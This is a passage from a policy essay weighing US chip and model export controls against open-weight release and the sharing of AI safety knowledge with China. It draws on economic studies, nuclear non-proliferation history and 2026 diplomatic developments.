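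The other argument is that a lead may grow by itself. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models can then take over part of the research. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which nobody can catch up with the leader.

Ding's main objection is that armies and economies take a long time to absorb a general-purpose technology. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. He expects AI to need similar adjustments. He cites a team of three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all their code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. He also doubts that China would quickly adopt the AI it built, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

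The two sides are partly discussing different capabilities. A government can use a hacking model almost as soon as it has one, while reorganising an army's supply system around AI could well take years. Anthropic also concedes part of Ding's point, since it treats adoption as a separate front in the competition and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

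The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic describes is also hard to derive from computing power alone. The company cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If each side's effective computing power grows 52-fold a year, as Epoch AI's figures imply, an 11-fold advantage equals a lead of log 11 / log 52 = 0.61 years, or about seven months. That is no more than the present gap. With the slow end of Anson Ho's range for progress in methods, the same calculation gives 12 months.

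This conversion is crude, since national totals are a poor guide to the size of any single training run. But it suggests that a two-year lead would require something more, such as slower Chinese progress without American outputs or faster American progress as AI takes over research, both of which Anthropic expects.

### How the leader would spend the time

Amodei considers a worldwide halt to AI development impossible because authoritarian states would carry on. He instead proposes slowing those states by a few years so that democracies can use part of that time to develop AI more carefully. Anthropic adds that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to require them.

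Denying rivals access does not oblige anyone to be careful, though. American companies also race each other, and they would keep doing so if their Chinese competitors were weaker. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies that combines regulation with industry standards. He admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even the simple proposals his company has made, so there is little reason for now to expect this premise to hold.

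Developers also shorten their lead when they use it to be cautious. Holding a model back for six months of testing, for example, reduces the lead by six months. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which would be difficult if developers were using much of it for caution.

Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks the prospects for cooperation are best when the United States is well ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees, and that he sees the American lead as the reason Beijing wants to discuss limits at all.

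### What denial costs

The most obvious cost of denying rivals access is lost sales. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and still influential, argues for a "pro-export" policy in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Many who share this preference want the world, including China, to depend on American technology. Amodei compares that to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Feith argues, more practically, that chips are one layer of the industry and that selling them to China helps Chinese model and cloud companies compete with American ones everywhere else.

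Denial can also hurt developers in the leading state. Lawfare notes that a ban on foreign nationals using frontier models would bar most engineers at American laboratories from using their own products. A loose definition of a distillation attack could threaten American start-ups that train on other models' outputs for ordinary reasons.

Fedasiuk tries to limit these drawbacks. He wants an independent body to verify accusations before the government imposes sanctions, because the evidence so far has come from the companies making the accusations. The dispute over Kimi K3 supports his argument. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and Moonshot denied it. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who judged from the dates that Fable 5 "likely had no impact". Fedasiuk also proposes requiring companies to disclose which models their products use, and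 funding American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones.

### What the lead is for

Advocates of denying access disagree about whether to sell China older chips. Feith, who wants the widest possible lead, opposes selling even the H200, which is less advanced than the Blackwell. Amodei, who wants time for safety, would sell no chips at all. According to Tom's Hardware, Bessent has suggested selling Blackwells once Nvidia's newest products are two to four steps ahead of them. That policy would preserve a gap without maximizing it.

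Others in government have treated the controls as something to trade. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said made the controls "something like a bargaining chip". The controls are useful in bargaining only if the government is willing to lift them, and Feith and Amodei do not want them lifted.

Another argument for denying access is that it protects revenue. An essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that investors fund data centres because they expect today's models to pay for the next ones, and that cheap models built partly by copying undermine that expectation. This is a reason to withhold model outputs, though revenue also gives Nvidia a reason to sell chips. Fedasiuk wants to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from theft but not from competition. An article in Just Security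 focuses mainly on keeping copied capabilities away from the Chinese military.

*China's AI Heist*, a Stanford FSI essay by Jared Dunnmon on countering unauthorised distillation, notes that the resulting open-weight models are becoming small enough to run on laptops and phones without sending data to a remote server. Chip controls aimed at large data centres would do little to limit their use.

### Facts and values

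The first two premises and most of the third are empirical. The first two depend on chip output, smuggling and the effect of enforcement, which people can measure, though poorly. The third depends on how fast AI improves itself and how fast armies can use it.

Whether the delay is good depends on whose lead one prefers. Amodei's preference comes from his fear of AI-enabled autocracy. He argues that even a stable balance of power would be bad, because each authoritarian state could still use AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could not hope to resist. Whether AI would have that effect is an empirical question, and Ding thinks Anthropic assumes too much. How much risk to accept to prevent it is a value judgement.

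The fourth premise includes both a prediction about what American companies and officials will do and a standard for doing it well. Amodei's standard includes limits on democratic governments, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance with AI. Some parts of the fifth premise, such as lost sales, can be measured, but no measurement can determine how many lost sales, or how much lost cooperation, a month's delay is worth. A Chinese official could accept the first three premises and conclude that China should build its own chips faster.

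## The case against denial and for open release

Critics of denial usually argue both that withholding chips, models and knowledge fails and that a state gains more by spreading its AI than by hoarding it. A government could accept the first argument and still see no reason to publish its best models.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* conflates the two. It argues that control of chokepoints no longer decides who leads in AI. Chokepoints are the few inputs, such as advanced chips, that the United States and its allies control and rivals need. As evidence, the essay cites Chinese models' 41% share of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. But those figures measure popularity, and Chinese models could be just as popular whether chip controls had set them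 back by a year or not at all. The essay also grants that controls "may buy time", which is all Amodei wants from them.

### The argument that denial fails

The argument against denial has three premises: goods and knowledge leak, the country that is behind builds substitutes for what it cannot buy, and the lead is too short to be worth much. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, defends all three in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), though his main target is deregulation. American politicians and companies often say that safety rules would make the country lose its lead over China, and he answers that the lead would last only months anyway.

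Abiri cites the leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023 and a breach at OpenAI the same year. He adds that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. Employment contracts can protect particular secrets, but researchers who change jobs take their general skills with them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) states that export controls have historically had "limited long-run success" in stopping technology from spreading.

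Defenders of the controls answer that the aim is to slow and reduce China's progress at the frontier, not to stop it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, takes this position and lists the opposite view among its "myths" (FDD 2025). Leaks are therefore a good argument against expecting permanent denial, but a weaker one against using the controls to gain time.

Abiri uses Stanford's figures to argue that leads are short. The top American model's lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and during 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. But Arena percentages and scores on easy tests are poor measures of a lead, and the lead has not collapsed when measured in months. Abiri's conclusion still holds, because Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, which is still short.

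Substitution is the most serious of the three premises. If denial makes Chinese companies more inventive, China will sooner be able to do without what the United States is withholding.

### The study of thirty chip companies

Abiri supports this premise partly with a study of 30 semiconductor companies. He reports that the companies affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents, and takes this to suggest that controls "strengthened rather than weakened competitive capabilities". The passage comes between discussions of Chinese firms' responses to the controls and of Chinese AI developers, so a reader would naturally assume the companies were Chinese.

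Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers the sellers, which are companies based in the United States and allied countries. Schumacher used their statements to investors to identify those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 chip controls, and those affected by neither. He then compared the two years before each measure with the two years after.

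| Change after the measure | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings, 2019 | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending, 2022 | +68% | +27% |
| Patent filings, 2022 | no data yet | no data yet |

The last row is empty because patent offices take 18 months to publish applications. The study's introduction nevertheless states that the companies affected in 2022 also filed more patent applications, which may explain Abiri's wording.

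Higher spending does not show faster progress, because a company can also spend more when engineers become expensive or the next improvement is harder to find. Schumacher's first explanation, which is simpler, is that the affected companies had more money to spend on everything, because the 2022 controls covered chips for AI data centres and these companies were selling into the AI boom.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that controls could deprive American chipmakers of money for research. CEPA, another Washington think tank, cites a New York Federal Reserve finding that controls cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year of a complete break with China, which would go far beyond the present controls. In the model, firms in mainland China would gain only $9 billion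 of new sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain $62 billion. Schumacher found no damage to research so far, but he studied a period of extraordinary demand, and lost sales in China could hurt more in a slump.

### What Chinese firms did

The best evidence for substitution comes from an older measure, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of certain civilian products with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

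Importers of the controlled products bought 89.5% less of them from the United States, and suppliers in other countries did not make up the difference. Relative to the comparison group, these importers raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the same technologies.

The quadrupling started from a low base. Patent applications rose by 0.07 per supplier per year, from roughly one for every 50 firms to one for every 11. The importers' sales also fell by 3.4%. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the effect on patents remained, but the effect on research spending was no longer statistically significant. They leave open whether any of this led to lasting technological improvement.

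Studies of recent sanctions give the substitution argument less support. These sanctions use the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive certain American goods and technology. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that firms' research spending relative to their size rose by 16.58% after listing, while their innovation output stayed flat or fell.

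Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, distrust ratios of research spending to assets. In their data for 2015 to 2022, listed firms' assets shrank and their research spending did not change significantly. If a firm's assets shrink by 14% and its research spending stays the same, the ratio rises by 16% even though the firm is doing no more research.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of firms' patents. The entire drop in number came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields, much as it did among the suppliers after 2007. Domestic suppliers seem to invent more when an imported product is cut off, but firms seem to invent less when they lose American collaborators.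 None of these studies shows that Chinese firms can make the equivalent of a leading Nvidia chip.

Feith's objection that China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules has some documentary support. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes a Chinese roadmap from September 2015 that aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025. The roadmap came over two years before the United States restricted chip sales to the telecoms company ZTE. But CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made the plan urgent, because buyers now fear losing their foreign suppliers. The 2007 results fit this argument, since most of the response came from private firms, which are less bound by state plans. However, the sample had too few state-owned firms to be sure that they responded differently.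 Controls probably speed up substitution, but nobody has measured by how much for AI chips, or whether the acceleration outweighs the delays at Chinese laboratories.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) suggests that losing access to American science may not hold China back. It traces scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers used them in papers. But a shared phrase is only a rough sign of where an idea came from, and an even rougher sign of whether the inventor needed it.

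### The argument that release succeeds

The case for release starts from the largely undisputed premise that free models attract users. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capability of American ones for a fraction of the cost, and credits open release with letting them catch up in adoption while still behind in quality. Downloads show which models developers are working with, though they do not amount to revenue, as Just Security's essay acknowledges.

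The next premise is that users improve the models they adopt. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official American and Chinese open models with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, with the largest advantage among small models. This advantage is partly due to the larger number of adapted versions, since the best of 1,792 models will tend to beat the best of 189 even if most adaptations achieve nothing. Rivals can also download the improved versions.

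The premise that adoption gives the releasing state influence is harder to defend, because a government cannot threaten to withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters answer that the influence is less direct. Just Security's essay predicts that whichever country's models others build on will collect the commercial returns and shape standards for years. This is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that any government has won a vote or had a standard adopted because its country's model was popular.

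### The American version

As one of two alternatives to denying other countries AI technology, the United States is pursuing what officials call "full-stack AI export", in which American companies sell foreign buyers chips, models and the related software as a package. The buyers then need American suppliers for new chips and updates, so the United States keeps some control.

Open weights offer no such control. The main statement in their favour is Microsoft's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies. The signatories recall that the open-source programmers of the 1980s rejected tight control over code, and that their successors' software now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, claiming that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty",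 according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models. The letter's comparison with software supports only half of its title, because open-source code has been enormously useful to American companies but just as available to Chinese ones.

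Amodei objects that developers cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. Nvidia replies, in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that people can misuse closed models too. That is true, but it does not answer Amodei, because a company that finds criminals using its closed model can shut their accounts, which it cannot do once they have a copy of the weights.

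### The Chinese version

Releasing a model's weights helps a Chinese developer cope with a shortage of chips. A company with too few chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines. Tech Policy Press lists this among the motives for release, along with attracting investors and staff. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage of computing power, and adds that it gives Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US congressional commission USCC, similarly credits the open ecosystem with keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) also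 attributes the releases to a wish for prestige and an attempt to undercut the revenue of American laboratories.

Whether American controls caused this turn is less certain. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied language-model projects in the weeks around four US policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week in the group they treat as Chinese and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of about one copy per project every seven or eight weeks. They assigned copies to countries by the hour of the day, counting everything before 6 p.m. as Chinese. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes copies made during Europe's whole working day. Both Beijing and Washington were also promoting open-source development before the chip controls.

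The main doubt about the Chinese strategy is financial. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), the companies' business plans may not last and state support may not continue. In July 2026 Xi Jinping still urged his audience to "encourage open-source", as CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports, though officials are now considering limits on the most capable models.

In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing defends openness more generally, arguing that Washington has recast ordinary technical questions as security threats. Distillation, for example, is a common technique of uncertain legal status, and American companies have used similar methods on each other. Treating it as a threat lets OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep competitors out. Developing countries must then accept a foreign company's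 rules or spend years building their own systems. Xiao expects the world to split into blocs, with higher costs for everyone and less cooperation on dangers such as military AI.

Xiao asks for "a sustainable balance" rather than unlimited openness, but offers no test for telling a real security limit from a commercial one. The two often coincide. For example, Anthropic has both a commercial and a security reason to stop Chinese companies from copying a model that can break into computer systems. Xiao's best reply is that, because of this overlap, the companies should not be the ones to decide.

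### Where the two arguments conflict

Meta's decision to publish Llama's weights is a difficult case for American supporters of open release. Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI. Supporters expect this kind of adoption to bring influence, but it helped Chinese developers get started on models that have now overtaken American ones in downloads.

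The premises are also in tension. Critics of denial say that people who lose a technology will build their own, while supporters of release say that people who adopt a technology will come to depend on it. If substitutes are easy to build, dependence is shallow and the influence won't last. If they are hard to build, cutting people off would hurt them, and denial might work after all. Google's Android shows both effects. Because it was open, it became a common platform for phone makers, including Huawei. When the United States cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, Huawei's phone business suffered, and the company developed its own operating system.

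Denial could fail against China while open release wins influence elsewhere. China has the money and engineers to replace what it is denied, whereas most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model. But a developer cannot publish weights for Kenya without also publishing them for China. Full-stack export avoids this problem because the seller chooses the buyer, though the seller must then compete with free models.

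An open release helps rivals more when it comes from the leader. If an American company published its best model, any Chinese developer with enough chips could close the measured gap in a day, and the American company would lose much of its revenue. A Chinese company that publishes its best model gives American developers little they don't already have, and it gives up sales that it may not have had the chips to serve. Open release therefore suits the follower much better than the leader. American companies could lose less by publishing only models about as good as the best Chinese open ones, but Tech Policy Press notes that they currently keep even their trailing models closed.

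## The case for sharing safety knowledge with rivals

A state can keep its most capable AI technology from a rival but share knowledge that makes the rival's AI less likely to cause a disaster. This is more selective than publishing a model's weights, which gives everyone its capabilities. Supporters argue that sharing safety knowledge is in the leading state's own interest. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model that could break into computers, American networks would be as exposed as Chinese ones.

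Suppose, for illustration, that such an accident would cost the leader $1 trillion and that a safety method would lower its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. Giving the rival the method would be worth $5 billion a year to the leader, which should share it if the boost to the rival's capabilities costs the leader less than that. But the rival may run more models once they are safer. If the method halves the risk per model and the rival then runs twice as many, the leader gains nothing.

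Safety talks can also help a state learn about its rival. Former US officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing could learn the same things about Washington.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which safety research a state could safely do with a rival and considers four risks.

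Joint safety work could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, because some safety techniques also improve performance. A state might object to that even if both sides gained equally, since it would rather be the only one to gain. The work could also help the rival more than the leader, which would narrow the gap. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, a study of how well models could attack a country's digital infrastructure might require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A hostile partner could also use the work to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

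Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Reason it may be safe | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | It can be limited to checking claims both sides already know | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security systems |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | It mostly writes down shared knowledge | States may shape standards to suit their own companies |
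| Infrastructure | Testing software or a joint computing cluster | General testing software reveals little | The same tools and chips can serve other purposes |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model's hacking ability | Measuring a model doesn't directly improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance also make it more capable |

They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't rule out work on any of the four. Their ranking covers only risks, because they didn't assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do.

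The risks of sharing vary a great deal within each category. A joint evaluation for biased answers would reveal almost nothing of military value. By contrast, telling models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better results on evaluations and is now part of how some reasoning models work. Sharing a technique like that before it became public would have helped a rival considerably.

### Sharing a way to verify agreements

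Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used in any one training run. Each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would trust a verification method the other had developed alone. Developing one together would add little to either side's capabilities, because measuring how much computing power a run uses doesn't make the model better.

A good precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it had not entered into force. The experiment helped them settle how to check compliance, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

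Secrecy is a bigger problem. A method built into the chips could require detailed knowledge of their design, which US export controls are partly meant to protect. Inspectors in a data centre could also learn how its owners guard it. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for monitoring devices that don't depend on the chips' details, which would avoid some of these problems.

A partner could also build a flaw into the verification method and use it to fake compliance. A state that believed the false results would keep to the limit while its rival trained larger models, so a bad method could be worse than none. Developing the method in public and paying people to find flaws would help, especially with software. But a country could still tamper with the hardware in its own data centres.

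Verification therefore deserves its place in the ranking if the method checks a few declared facts from outside the chip. That ranking would be harder to defend for methods that need access to chip designs. The benefit of both kinds of method depends on having an agreement to verify, and the two countries have no agreement limiting AI development.

### Sharing a training method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case because developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following ordinary instructions. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

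OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT shows how large the second effect can be. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful. A follower short of chips would want such a method even if it had no interest in safety.

Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety technique that improves performance, but they don't rank training methods. By their criteria, a new method like this would be a poor candidate for sharing. It would advance the frontier if neither side already had it, and help the follower more than the leader if only the leader had it. Explaining it properly could also reveal how the leader trains its models.

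Withholding reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would achieve nothing now, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 and Chinese developers already use the technique. The question of whether to share matters for methods that leading companies have not published.

A rival has the most reason to adopt safety methods that also make its models more useful, but sharing those methods does the most to reduce the leading state's advantage. Sharing a method that only improves safety gives up little of that advantage, but the rival may not use it if it makes models slower or less helpful.

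### Atoms for Peace

States faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, which can produce both electricity and bombs. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under separate agreements, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

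The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made help with peaceful nuclear technology part of a wider bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they gained a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament.

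India, which never joined the treaty, used help meant for peaceful purposes to develop a nuclear explosive. Canada had given it a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

### Whether the help spread the bomb

Matthew Kroenig's 2009 article *Importing the Bomb* studied sensitive nuclear assistance between governments since 1951. He defines this as help with designing a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that can make such material. He found that recipients were more likely than comparable states to acquire nuclear weapons, after accounting for differences such as wealth and security threats.

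By a rough count, a dozen states received this kind of help, and four of them (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) built nuclear weapons, a rate of about one in three. Six of the other 180 or so states have built them, or about one in 30.

That tenfold difference overstates the effect, because governments that want a bomb are more likely to seek such help. Pakistan helped North Korea with uranium, but North Korea's first test used plutonium from its own reactor. Kroenig's statistical controls account for some differences between states, but he could not directly measure how much each government wanted a weapon.

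In his 2009 article *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received this help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Civilian projects train people and build facilities that a government can later use for weapons.

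In his simplest comparison, states with at least one agreement were several times as likely to start a weapons programme as states with none. But the average state's chance of starting one in a given year is well under 1%, so even a large proportional increase leaves it small.

Kroenig was among the critics who replied to Fuhrmann in *International Security*, since his own research attributes the danger to sensitive help. Signed agreements are also a loose measure of actual help, because some lead to large projects and others to very little. And a government may sign civilian agreements because it already wants a bomb, in which case the agreements are partly a result of that aim.

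In 2017, Nicholas Miller disputed the wider belief that civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he found that states with nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000 were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He agreed that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argued that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and leave the state with more to lose from sanctions. Jacques Hymans went further in a study of Yugoslavia, arguing that foreign help can weaken a weapons effort by giving its best scientists opportunities abroad.

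Miller studied nuclear energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied nuclear agreements, so both could be right. The evidence against sharing is strongest for help with making weapons material, the hardest part of building a bomb. The evidence on sharing civilian reactors remains disputed.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

Atoms for Peace mostly helped states that were far behind. A better test of sharing with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too.

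In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of its weapon locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough for American officials to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

Later locks were more closely integrated with the weapon, which made them harder to explain safely. The United States considered similar help for China in the 1990s and for Pakistan after 2001, but did not provide the locks to either. In 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that Washington had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, including with helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. American officials worried that sharing the locks might be illegal and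 might reveal too much, while Pakistani officials feared that any American technology would contain a hidden off switch.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the same fears about AI, that sharing could expose secrets and give a partner a chance to do harm. The history suggests that a leading state can share the idea behind a safety device more easily than the device itself. It is less clear how much the idea helped the Soviet Union, which was also developing its own controls.

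### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, RLHF makes a model better at its work. Engineers also knew how to build a reliable lock, but nobody has an equally reliable way to control an advanced AI model, so the leading state has less to offer than the United States had in 1962.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh this material and monitor the plants that make it. But someone can copy an AI model's weights in secret, and a company can use the same model to write software and to attack it. AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because inspectors can count them, but the chips also have many ordinary uses.

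The treaty's bargain doesn't fit the two countries either. It offered peaceful technology to states that gave up the bomb, while China already has frontier or near-frontier models and shows no sign of giving them up. Kroenig and Fuhrmann studied whether a state ever got the bomb, not how many months a follower trails a leader, so their results can't be converted into an estimate for AI. The difference between kinds of help still applies, because calling knowledge "safety" doesn't guarantee that it will be used only for safety, just as calling a reactor "peaceful" doesn't guarantee peaceful use.

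### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety.

On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

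Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

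Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The channel can hardly function without a shared definition of an incident, which is among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe to work on.

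Trump rejected closer cooperation almost immediately. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

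His objection is a good argument against sharing an unpublished training method. It is a weaker argument against a channel for reporting incidents, since one government can warn another that a model is out of control without explaining how to build it. Still, a detailed warning about a hacking model would reveal some of what the model can do.

Bessent continued to support the talks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that he had announced the dialogue's launch. But six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November talks had not yet taken place and that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

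Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), which leaves little room for China's proposed world AI organisation.

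The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, edited by Xiong, includes Xi's appeal for human control but mentions no such agreement. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips and rented computing power. The administration evidently thinks it can discuss safety with China while denying it technology.

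So far, the governments have publicly exchanged views and promises. None of these announcements mentions sharing a safety method, test result or incident report. The governments may have shared these privately, but their statements don't even establish that the channel is working.

Researchers share more safety knowledge than governments do. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-authors. The United States and China also took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version came out in May 2024.

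## Do controls on chips slow a follower?

Chips are easier to withhold than anything else that goes into a model, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies each chip with data. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they need buildings and power supplies that are visible to satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

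Developers need chips for research, for training and for serving customers, so a shortage affects everything they do.

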